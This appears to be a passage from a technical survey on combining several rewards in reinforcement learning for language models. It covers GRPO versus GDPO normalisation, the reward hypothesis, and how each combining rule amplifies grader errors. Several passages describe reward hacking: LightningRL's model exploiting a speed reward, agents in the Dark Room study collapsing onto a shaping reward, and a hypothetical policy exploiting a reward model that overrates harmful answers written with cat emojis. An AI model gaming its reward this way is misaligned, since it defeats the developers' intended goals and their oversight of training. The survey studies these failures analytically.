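The calculation doesn't support this. The deviations from the mean are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) for the first reward and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) for the second, with equal standard deviations. The normalised scores are therefore (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel at equal weights. Unequal weights would prevent the cancellation, but they would also make the weighted totals differ, so GRPO would give nonzero advantages too. With two binary rewards and totals of 1, the same cancellation happens in a group of any size, because one reward is always 1 minus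 the other.

With three rewards and four responses, the claim can hold. If the responses earn (1, 1, 0, 0) on the first reward, (0, 0, 1, 0) on the second and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the third, every total is again 1, but GDPO gives advantages of about −0.15, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 before the batch step. It favours the last two responses because they earned the rarer rewards, even though the developer weighted all three rewards equally.

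*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for continuous rewards in general, GRPO's advantage for a response depends on that response's rewards only through their weighted sum, if the other responses are held fixed. The paper treats this as a loss of information, but a weighted sum is meant to ignore everything except the total, so this is an objection to GRPO only if one doesn't fully trust the weights.

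A stronger argument for normalising each reward separately is that it handles conflicting rewards better. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which trains with GDPO, notes that opposing rewards can shrink GRPO's shared denominator towards zero, which amplifies noise. Suppose four responses earn (1, 1, 0, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1, 0.98) on the other. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, and GRPO gives the last response an advantage of −1.7, although its total is only 0.02 lower than the others. GDPO gives it −0.02 before normalising across the batch, because it divides each reward by a spread of about 0.5.

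### Results against GRPO

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The tool-calling scores are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for using software tools. For mathematics, they used the plain correctness and length rewards described earlier. For coding, they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems, with rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The coding figures below are averages over four benchmarks.

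| Task and model | GRPO: main score | GDPO: main score | GRPO: other measure | GDPO: other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% correct format |
| Tool calling, 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% correct format |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% too long |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% too long |
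| Coding, two rewards | 60.9% | 63.4% | 12.3% too long | 12.1% too long |
| Coding, three rewards | 61.9% | 62.0% | 15.5% too long | 12.1% too long |

With three coding rewards, GDPO also cut the share of programs with errors from 14.2% to 12.8%. In the smallest mathematics model, accuracy on the training problems began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. The gains are fairly consistent but often small. On the other mathematics benchmarks, GRPO sometimes scored up to 0.9 points higher for the two larger models. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and both methods left accuracy on it below that of the original models.

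Two ablations change only the order of normalising and adding. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe images, with rewards for precision, for coverage of a reference caption and for fluent language. Normalising first raised the score on DCScore, a benchmark of correctness and completeness, from 43.3 before training to 52.0, while adding first lowered it to 38.0. Normalising first also improved the model on the other two benchmarks, and adding first made it worse.

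*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many sampled answers agreed, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own words. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% without it. By step 280 the gap had widened to 67.2% against 46.5%. When the rewards were added first, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. With separate normalisation, the two were similar in size. This is direct evidence that a reward's spread acts as a hidden weight. But separate normalisation alone did not keep training stable. Without an extra penalty to preserve entropy, accuracy collapsed from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

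Neither ablation includes a plain sum with weights rescaled once to offset differences in the rewards' typical spreads. That comparison would show whether the benefit comes from putting the rewards on a common scale or from recalculating the spread for every prompt. Only the recalculation makes the exchange rate between rewards vary from prompt to prompt.

### An exchange rate that changes with each prompt

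Suppose a model gives 16 responses to a prompt, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and for brevity, and the two rewards have equal weights. Eight responses are correct, so correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, and normalisation multiplies the differences between correctness scores by 2. Only one response is short, so brevity has a standard deviation of 0.24, and normalisation multiplies the differences between brevity scores by 4.1. After normalisation, a point of brevity counts for about twice as much as a point of correctness.

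If the one short response is wrong, its advantage before the batch step is −1 + 3.87 = 2.87. A long correct answer gets 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. The developer's formula gives both responses 1 point, but the update weights the short wrong answer almost four times as heavily. On a prompt where half the answers were short and only one was correct, correctness would get the larger multiplier. This can help training, because a rare correct answer to a hard problem is often worth learning from, but the developer hasn't chosen which reward gets the larger multiplier.

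For binary rewards and large groups, normalising each reward separately changes what the policy update maximises. An ordinary update follows the gradient of the success rate p. Normalisation divides that gradient by √(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. On each prompt, GDPO therefore pushes towards a higher weighted sum of these functions, one for each reward, apart from the effects of clipping and any KL penalty. This makes its effective reward a nonlinear combination of the success rates. The function is steepest near 0 and 1, so with equal weights, raising correct formatting from 90% to 100% counts about three times as much as raising correctness from 50% to 60%. Unlike the concave functions that favour balance, GDPO's effective reward gives extra value to finishing an objective that the model has nearly mastered.

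Normalising each reward separately can also amplify small errors. Suppose all responses are equally fluent, but a grader's fluency scores differ by random errors of about 0.01. Normalisation scales those errors to a standard deviation of 1, the same as for real differences in correctness. In a plain sum, the errors would hardly matter as long as the responses differed in correctness.

If every response to a prompt is wrong, the correctness scores tie, and only the other rewards affect the update. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LightningRL*, when they trained diffusion language models, which can generate several tokens at once, for accuracy and speed. Normalising the two rewards separately left fewer pairs of responses with nearly identical advantages and made training smoother. But when all the responses to a prompt were wrong, speed dominated the reward, and they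 say the model often exploited this. They therefore kept only prompts with at least one correct response and a sufficient difference in speed between responses.

### The Dark Room study

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies a severe case of this problem in GRPO. Language model agents performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure. Because successes were rare, Wang added a shaping reward, a small extra reward at each step meant to guide learning. The agent predicted its next observation, and the shaping reward was λ times the improvement in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards total at most λ per episode, and λ was normally 0.1, so they look harmless next to the 10 points for success.

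When all attempts in a group fail, the task rewards tie. If the shaping reward is then the main source of variation, and sᵢ is the total improvement in attempt i, the advantage is approximately

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient λ cancels, so changing it did little to control the size of the advantages. Wang tested values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2 respectively. They were so large because the software pooled individual steps, up to 200 per group, and one score in a large pool can lie many standard deviations from the mean. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

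Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the shaping reward, which strongly suggests that the division caused the collapse. However, λ stops cancelling when it is so small that other differences in reward, such as penalties for invalid actions, are comparable in size. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its claim about collapse excludes runs with separate normalisation, so it doesn't test GDPO.

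GDPO's formula suggests that it only partly protects the shaping reward's weight. Suppose the developer gives the task reward a weight of 1 and the normalised shaping reward a weight of 0.1, and the two rewards are unrelated. In a group where every attempt fails, the typical advantage is 0.1 before the batch step. If 90% of the groups fail completely, the standard deviation over the batch is about 0.33, and the batch step raises that advantage to 0.3. If all the groups fail completely, the advantage rises to 1, and the weight again has no effect. If the developer instead multiplies the shaping reward by λ before normalising it, λ cancels in every group, including those with successes.

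### Keeping the stated weights

The simplest way to keep a fixed exchange rate between rewards is to stop dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, so that the advantage is the weighted total minus the group's mean. This also fixes the problem in the two-response example, since totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5 and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. With binary rewards and groups of two or three, every reward that varies has the same standard deviation, so GDPO before its batch step differs from this method only by a constant factor. Normalising each reward separately starts to change the exchange rate in groups of four or more.

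Results for this simpler method are mixed. It prevented collapse in Wang's study. In the translation experiments, the judge rated it above GRPO in four of five combinations of model and language, but below MO-GRPO in all five. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the 1.5B model trained with this method reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, whereas with ordinary GRPO it did so 76.3% of the time.

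A likely reason is that the correctness reward covered a range of 6 points and the format reward a range of 1. When the responses tied on correctness, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scaled any differences in format up to the usual size of an advantage. Without that division, the differences stayed small. If so, the amplification that ruined Wang's agents helped the tool-calling model learn its format. Amplifying a minor reward is useful if pursuing it also leads towards the main goal, and not otherwise.

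In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted total and change only the denominator. They observe that the variance in GRPO's denominator is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of rewards, so the reward with the largest spread dominates it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations. For two rewards, it divides by 2 if they are perfectly correlated and by about 1.41 if they are uncorrelated. Within one prompt, the advantages keep the same proportions as in GRPO, so only the relative influence of different prompts changes. However, if two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated but have unequal spreads, the correlations add up to zero, leaving only a tiny constant in the denominator, and the advantages become enormous.

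The CorrGRPO experiments include a comparison of GRPO and GDPO by researchers who did not develop either method. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to write programs with seven rewards, including valid syntax, successful execution, passing all tests and speed. The table gives the average percentage of programs that passed every test on four benchmarks:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
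|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO and GRPO are within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller model sizes, and GDPO leads by 1.6 points at 7B. CorrGRPO has the highest average at every size, although its developers had more reason to tune it than to tune the other methods. These results suggest that training can go well without changing how much each reward counts relative to the others, and that GDPO's advantage is less general than the NVIDIA experiments imply. Among the gains from separate normalisation whose cause was measured, the clearest is in the study by Joarder and colleagues, where one reward's gradient was at least ten times the other's.

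## Whether one reward can represent several objectives

Nearly every method described so far updates the policy using a single number. Some researchers think this loses nothing, because one well-chosen reward can represent any set of goals. The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. If the hypothesis is true, separate component rewards are only a convenience for the designer. Otherwise, there are combinations of goals that no algorithm maximising one reward can achieve, however well the developer tunes it.

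### The dispute over "reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose the related hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. One of their examples is a squirrel rewarded only for reducing its hunger. To eat well, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals about the hiding places. These subgoals can compete for the squirrel's time, but they don't need separate rewards because each matters only as far as it reduces hunger. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned to balance attack and defence in Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated such skills as separate objectives and struggled to integrate them. The best argument for a scalar reward is that a single final goal settles every trade-off between the means to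 it.

The argument doesn't cover goals that matter for their own sake. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that most real tasks have several such goals. A self-driving car should keep travel time, energy use and expected harm low, and none of these is merely a means to the others. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that multi-objective learning is a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums can miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front. They also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general than methods for scalar ones, because a scalar is a vector with one entry.

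Their strongest argument is probably that priorities can change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can switch to a new policy when they do, but an agent trained only on the total can't, because the total doesn't show how much each objective contributed. This holds even if a single reward represents the current priorities perfectly.

Their biological evidence is less convincing. They point out that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty, so the relative value of the two isn't fixed. But hunger and thirst can be part of the state, and a single reward can depend on the state, as Xu's effective reward does.

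Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three claims:

- Some reward makes a given policy optimal.
- One reward ranks all policies as the developer would.
- A developer can find such a reward.

### Making a given policy optimal

The theorems mostly concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how to make any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state uniquely optimal. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. In the running example, where A earns (10, 0), B earns (0, 10) and C earns (4, 4), a reward of 0 for C and −1 for A and B makes C the best choice, although C never has the highest weighted sum.

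Such a reward is of little use because anyone who can write it already knows what the agent should do in every state. Silver and colleagues also consider this kind of encoding trivial and say they mean something much stronger.

Even this weak claim fails for some policies. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that keeps to those actions is optimal, however it chooses among them. If an even mix of A and B is optimal, then A alone and B alone are optimal too, so no Markov reward can make the mix the only optimal policy. Nor can a Markov reward express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is going left in some states and right in others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a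 task has one and construct it if so.

### Reproducing the whole ranking

Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the optimal one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. They prove that this requirement is very restrictive. Suppose a criterion ranks policies by their value vectors alone, and all the objectives share a discount factor and transition probabilities. If any Markov reward ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, the same way as the criterion, then some weighted sum of the component rewards does too.

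The proof uses the fact that a policy's value under any reward is a linear function of its discounted frequencies. Two policies with the same value vector tie under the criterion, so they must also tie under the single reward. The value under the single reward therefore depends on the frequencies only through the component values. This dependence must be linear because the frequencies fill a solid region, in which an interior point can move in every direction. The single reward then ranks policies exactly as a weighted sum of the component values does.

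In the running example, the max-min rule fails this test because it gives A and B a score of 0 each but their even mix a score of 5. Under a single reward, the mix's value is the average of A's and B's, so if A and B tie, the mix ties with them. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can reproduce the max-min ranking only if one objective's value is never higher than the others' under any policy, in which case the others don't affect the ranking.

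A weighted sum also fails to represent strict priorities, though the failure is less obvious. If correctness comes first, A is the best policy, and any weighted sum that gives correctness more weight than brevity selects it. The problem appears when C, worth (4, 4), is compared with a policy that chooses A 39.9% of the time and B otherwise, worth (3.99, 6.01). C ranks higher under a strict priority, but it ranks higher under a weighted sum only if the weight on correctness is more than 201 times the weight on brevity. If the share of A rises to 39.99%, the ratio has to exceed 2,001. No finite ratio works for every pair of policies. The problem may lie as much with strict priorities as with scalar rewards.

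Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards can express almost no multi-objective tasks, but their theorem covers only criteria that depend on a policy's average return on each objective. If each response has to be balanced, a reward equal to the lower of its two scores ranks every policy correctly by the expected utility of the return. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the number of balanced responses can't be calculated from those averages.

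They prove a second limit for tasks with many steps. If two rewards have returns that rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A second reward therefore cannot turn the return into its logarithm, for example, a standard way to express aversion to risk. Silver and colleagues had listed risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent.

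Skalse and Abate allow an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state. They give it little importance, because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to use it. The exception matters a great deal for language models, because the state is the whole text so far, so the environment is always a tree. This is why a final reward can be any function of a response's scores.

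### Axioms for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of component rewards. The preferences compare probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward fits the preferences exactly when five axioms hold. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

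- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

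These four guarantee a utility function u over histories whose average ranks the distributions. The agent could then receive the change in utility at each step as its reward, but that change might depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Bowling and colleagues state it as an indifference between lotteries. In terms of utility, it means that putting the same step t in front of two histories h and h′ multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on t:

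$$u(t \cdot h) - u(t \cdot h') = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(h) - u(h')\big]$$

If h′ is the empty history, with a utility of zero, this becomes u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is the usual recursion for a return, where u(t) is the reward for step t and the discount factor γ(t) may vary from step to step.

Constraints on averages violate two of these axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this with an environment that has four possible histories, and the running example shows it too. Suppose the developer wants the highest correctness with an average brevity of at least 3. C meets the limit and A doesn't, so C is better. Mixing each equally with B gives (2, 7) for C and (5, 5) for A. Both mixes meet the limit, and the mix with A has the higher correctness, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

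Continuity fails too. The best policy is the 70/30 mix of A and B, worth (7, 3). C is worse than this policy and better than A, but no lottery between the two is exactly as good as C. Any lottery that gives A a chance breaks the limit, so it is worse than C, and a lottery that gives A no chance is just the best policy, which is better than C.

One can take this as a fault in either the reward hypothesis or the constraint. A developer who asks for an average brevity of 3 would probably not regard 2.99 as a complete failure, and a single reward might express that milder preference. A legal limit is different, because missing it even slightly may be a violation.

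Completeness is the axiom that people with several goals seem most likely to reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting incomparable goals and goals that have no common measure. A committee that can't decide between safety and helpfulness isn't indifferent between them. A developer can still write a reward for the committee, but in doing so decides a question that the committee left open. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

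### Objectives with different discount factors

The case for a weighted sum assumed that all objectives share a discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies objectives with different discount factors. His examples include a household robot that serves a couple who may not be equally patient.

Pitis requires the preferences of a robot and of each person it serves to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and to be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's choices matches tomorrow's ranking. The robot must also be indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the robot's value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state. Pitis proves that no rule for combining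 preferences can meet all these requirements if it must work for people with any discount factors and give each person some influence.

The reason is that today the agent weights objective i's value from tomorrow onwards by wᵢγᵢ, but tomorrow it will weight that value by wᵢ. The two sets of weights are proportional only if every γᵢ is the same.

Suppose a tutoring program gives enjoyment and learning equal weights but discounts enjoyment at 0.9 per lesson and learning at 0.99. Twenty lessons from now, it will choose between a game worth 3 points of enjoyment and an exercise worth 1 point of learning:

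| Time of comparison | Game | Exercise | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lessons ahead | 3 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.36 | 1 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 | Exercise |
| On the day | 3 | 1 | Game |

The program plans to choose the exercise but then chooses the game, although it has received no new information. To keep to its plan, it would have to multiply the relative weight of learning by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 after each lesson, a total factor of about 6.7 after 20 lessons. With fixed weights, it reverses its plan whenever the game is worth between 1 and 6.7 times as much as the exercise.

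Repeated reversals can leave an agent worse off. In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00 and always playing is worth 1.00. Playing once and then always working is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it repeats the calculation and plays again, so it ends up always playing, which is the worst of the three plans.

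Multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step fixes this. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, against 2.68 for playing one more day first, so the agent keeps to its plan. The reward now depends on history, but adding just one number per objective to the agent's state makes the reward Markov again.

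Staying consistent requires the weights to keep drifting. After 100 lessons, the tutoring program would weight learning nearly 14,000 times as heavily as enjoyment. Pitis argues against letting the first day's preferences determine decisions in the distant future. He suggests "historical discounting", which gradually replaces old weights with current ones but gives up a little consistency. This problem doesn't affect a language model whose rewards all share one discount factor, but it could matter for agents that work for long periods towards goals on different time scales.

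### Finding the reward

A suitable reward may exist even if no one can write it down. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help an engineer build a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot that must always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, some Markov reward expresses this requirement. But to write that reward, the designer has to list the states from which return is possible, and the list may be wrong if the environment changes.

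Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from preferences that satisfy the five axioms. The algorithm requires consistent preferences between lotteries, which a developer may not have if they can't say how much correctness they would trade for a point of brevity. Vamplew and colleagues argue that specifying several rewards is typically easier than designing one that captures everything. That seems right for the individual rewards, but the developer still has to choose how to combine them.

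Developers can at least test a proposed reward on a sample of attempts. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Their reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in retrieving evidence, with both scores between 0 and 1. A perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but retrieval progress can reverse the order of answers whose scores are closer. For example, an answer scored 0.8 with no retrieval progress gets 0.80, while one scored 0.6 with full progress gets 0.85. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each weight reversed the order of two attempts from the same group. This check takes little compute, but it covers only the kinds of attempts in the sample, and some of the reversals it counts may be desirable.

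### Why the ranking matters for stability

A small error in a reward can make a different policy score highest. If the reward is a weighted sum that reproduces the developer's whole ranking, the new policy is nearly as good as the old one by the developer's standard. Its behaviour may still be completely different, as it is when the policy switches from A to B near equal weights.

A reward that is right only at the optimum offers no such protection. Suppose the developer prefers A to C and C to B. Two possible rewards both make A optimal:

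| Reward | A | B | C | Best choice if A loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right only at the optimum | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | B |
| Right throughout | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | C |

The same small error leads to the developer's second choice with one reward and to the worst option with the other. Testing the fully trained policy before the error occurs wouldn't distinguish the two rewards, because both produce A.

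A constraint can cause the same problem. At the correct multiplier for a minimum average brevity of 3, A and B have the same combined reward, so the desired 70/30 mix is one of many optimal policies. If the reward for brevity rises by 1%, the only optimal policy is to always write one-word guesses.

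## How each combining rule passes on an error in one reward

The 1% error in the last example changed the effective reward, and the changed reward had a different best policy. The combining rule alone determines how much an error can change the effective reward. Some rules never enlarge an error, while others can turn an unnoticeable one into the largest difference between two responses.

Suppose every component score is wrong by at most ε on every response. The Lipschitz constant of a combining rule is the largest factor by which the rule can magnify such an error. If the constant is 3, for example, the effective reward is wrong by at most 3ε.

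### One constant for each rule

For a weighted sum, let rᵢ be the correct scores and r̂ᵢ the measured ones. Then

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i \hat r_i - \sum_i w_i r_i\Big| \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|\hat r_i - r_i| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the constant is 1. Xu proves this for his effective reward. Twice the correctness score minus the length score also has weights that add up to 1, but its constant is 3, because a correctness score that is too high and a length score that is too low both raise the total.

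The minimum also has a constant of 1. No score can fall by more than ε, so the minimum can't either. The score that was lowest can rise by at most ε, so the minimum can't rise by more than ε.

Under the Tchebycheff rule, each weighted shortfall changes by at most λᵢε, so the largest weighted shortfall changes by at most ε times the largest weight. This bound assumes a fixed ideal point. If the algorithm estimates the ideal point from the same faulty reward, the estimate and the policy's score can move in opposite directions, which doubles the bound.

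Logarithms have no such limit, because the slope of log r is 1/r, which grows without bound as r approaches 0. Misreading a score of 0.02 as 0.01 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, while the same error at 0.5 lowers it by only 0.02. The geometric mean also magnifies errors near 0. If one score is 1 and the other is 0, misreading the 0 as 0.01 raises the mean to 0.1, ten times the error, and misreading it as 0.0001 raises the mean to 0.01, a hundred times the error. The product of two scores between 0 and 1 ranks individual responses exactly as their geometric mean does, but its constant is only 2.

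Separate normalisation magnifies small grading errors, as in the earlier fluency example, and the magnification grows without limit as the spread of scores shrinks. If one of four otherwise equal scores is 0.001 too high, the normalised scores are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. An error of a millionth would give the same result without the tiny constant that software usually adds to the denominator. Normalisation completely removes an error that is the same for every response to a prompt, such as a grader marking them all 0.2 too high.

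A gate is even more sensitive to errors near its threshold, because the combined reward jumps there. If the easy reward counts only when the hard one reaches 0.5, scoring the hard reward as 0.499 instead of 0.500 removes the whole easy reward. Far from the threshold, small errors in the hard reward don't affect the gate.

| Combining rule | Lipschitz constant | Effect if only reward j is wrong by ε |
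|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, non-negative weights adding up to 1 | 1 | wⱼε |
| Any other weighted sum | Sum of the absolute weights | wⱼε, ignoring the sign |
| Minimum | 1 | Up to ε, or nothing if another score stays lower |
| Tchebycheff, fixed ideal point | Largest weight | Up to λⱼε, or nothing if another shortfall stays larger |
| Constraints, fixed multipliers | 1 plus the sum of the multipliers | λⱼε |
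| Sum of logarithms | Unbounded near zero | About ε/rⱼ |
| Geometric mean g of n scores | Unbounded near zero | About gε/(n rⱼ) |
| Separate normalisation | Unbounded as the spread shrinks | On the order of wⱼε/σⱼ |
| Gate | Infinite at the threshold | Up to the whole gated reward |

For rules that act on averages over many responses, ε is the error in the average.

The row for constraints needs a qualification because the multipliers change during training. In the running example, where the essay A earns (10, 0) and the one-word guess B earns (0, 10), suppose the grader scores brevity 0.5 too low every time. To reach a measured brevity average of 3, the agent has to choose B 35% of the time instead of 30%, which lowers average correctness from 7 to 6.5. The error has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.5. But if the threshold is 9.7, no policy can meet it, because even always choosing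 B gives a measured average of only 9.5, and the multiplier grows without limit.

The effect of an error also depends on its size relative to the differences between responses, which the constants don't show. Ten equal Tchebycheff weights give a constant of 0.1, but they also shrink those differences to a tenth. Murillo-González and colleagues, who trained the searching robot, rescale each return to between 0 and 1 using running estimates of the lowest and highest values seen. If true returns run from 0 to 10 and a fault records one return of 100, later differences on that objective shrink to a tenth for as long as the estimated maximum stays at 100.

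### When the lowest score is wrong

A weighted sum and the minimum can both have a constant of 1 and yet respond very differently to an error in a single reward. Suppose a response deserves 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for brevity and 0.9 for safety, but the grader wrongly gives it 0.1 for safety. The average of the three scores falls by 0.27, whereas the minimum falls by 0.7 because it depends only on the lowest score. Training on the minimum would then push the policy to make an already safe response safer, and improvements in correctness or brevity would not raise the reward.

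The minimum is much less sensitive than the average to scores that are too high. If a bug gives the same response a brevity score of 50, the average rises by more than 16, but the minimum rises only to 0.9. A policy that finds the bug therefore gains a great deal under a sum and almost nothing under the minimum. The exception is a false high score on the objective that should have been lowest. If the response is unsafe and deserves a safety score of 0.1, but the grader gives it 0.9, the minimum rises from 0.1 to 0.8 because nothing else in the formula measures safety.

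Random errors can also make the minimum rule score a lopsided response higher on average than a balanced one, although the rule is meant to favour balance. Suppose each of five scores is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. A response that deserves 0.5 on every objective almost always has at least one score that is too low, so its measured minimum averages 0.41. A response that deserves 0.45 on one objective and 0.9 on the other four has a measured minimum that averages 0.45, because the weak objective always has the lowest score.

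### A small average error is not enough

Every constant in the table assumes that ε limits the error on every response, but developers usually know only the average error. If the reward is 0 or 1, an automatic checker that misjudges 1% of answers has an average error of 0.01 but a worst error of 1.

The gap can be much wider for a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score responses. Let D(y) be the share of the training data made up of responses of kind y. The error on that kind, multiplied by D(y), is part of the average and so can't exceed it. This gives

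$$|\text{error}(y)| \le \frac{\text{average error}}{D(y)}$$

If a reward's average error is 0.001 and one kind of response makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, the reward can be wrong by as much as 10 on those responses. In a weighted sum, a weight of 0.1 would reduce that error to 1, which is still as much as a correct answer earns.

Reinforcement learning makes this gap dangerous because it changes how common each kind of response is. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure regret, the loss in true reward compared with the best policy, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Regret is certain to stay below L if the average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, is below

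$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of policy values}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

The smallest probability in the training data makes this condition very strict. For example, in a single-step problem (γ = 0) where the two ranges are equal and the rarest state-action pair makes up a millionth of the data, keeping regret below 10% requires an average error below about 0.00000007. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it much.

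One example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A reward model can learn to penalise ordinary harmful answers yet give a high score to ones in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that the mistake barely affects the average error, but a policy that discovers them can use them all the time. Collecting more varied data may not solve this. If there are at least 100 harmful styles with no responses in common, at least one of them makes up no more than 1% of the data, so an average error of 1% doesn't rule out a bad policy, whatever training data is chosen.

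This worst-case result shows that some reward model with a low average error leads to a bad policy, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they do not establish how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

### Several measures of the same goal

One way to deal with unreliable rewards is to measure the same goal several times. Some of the formulas that combine different goals, such as correctness and brevity, can also combine these scores, but for a different purpose. A response can deserve a high score for correctness and a low one for brevity, and the combining rule reflects how the developer wants to trade one off against the other. If five reward models all measure helpfulness on the same scale, any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong,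 and the rule estimates the right score.

Suppose four models correctly give a response 1 point and the fifth is badly wrong:

| Rule | Fifth model gives 6 | Fifth model gives −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | −4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | −2 |

The argument for the cautious rules in the last two rows is that overrating a response does more damage than underrating it, because training pushes the policy toward high scores. The minimum overrates a response only if all five models do. But one overly harsh model can rule out a good response.

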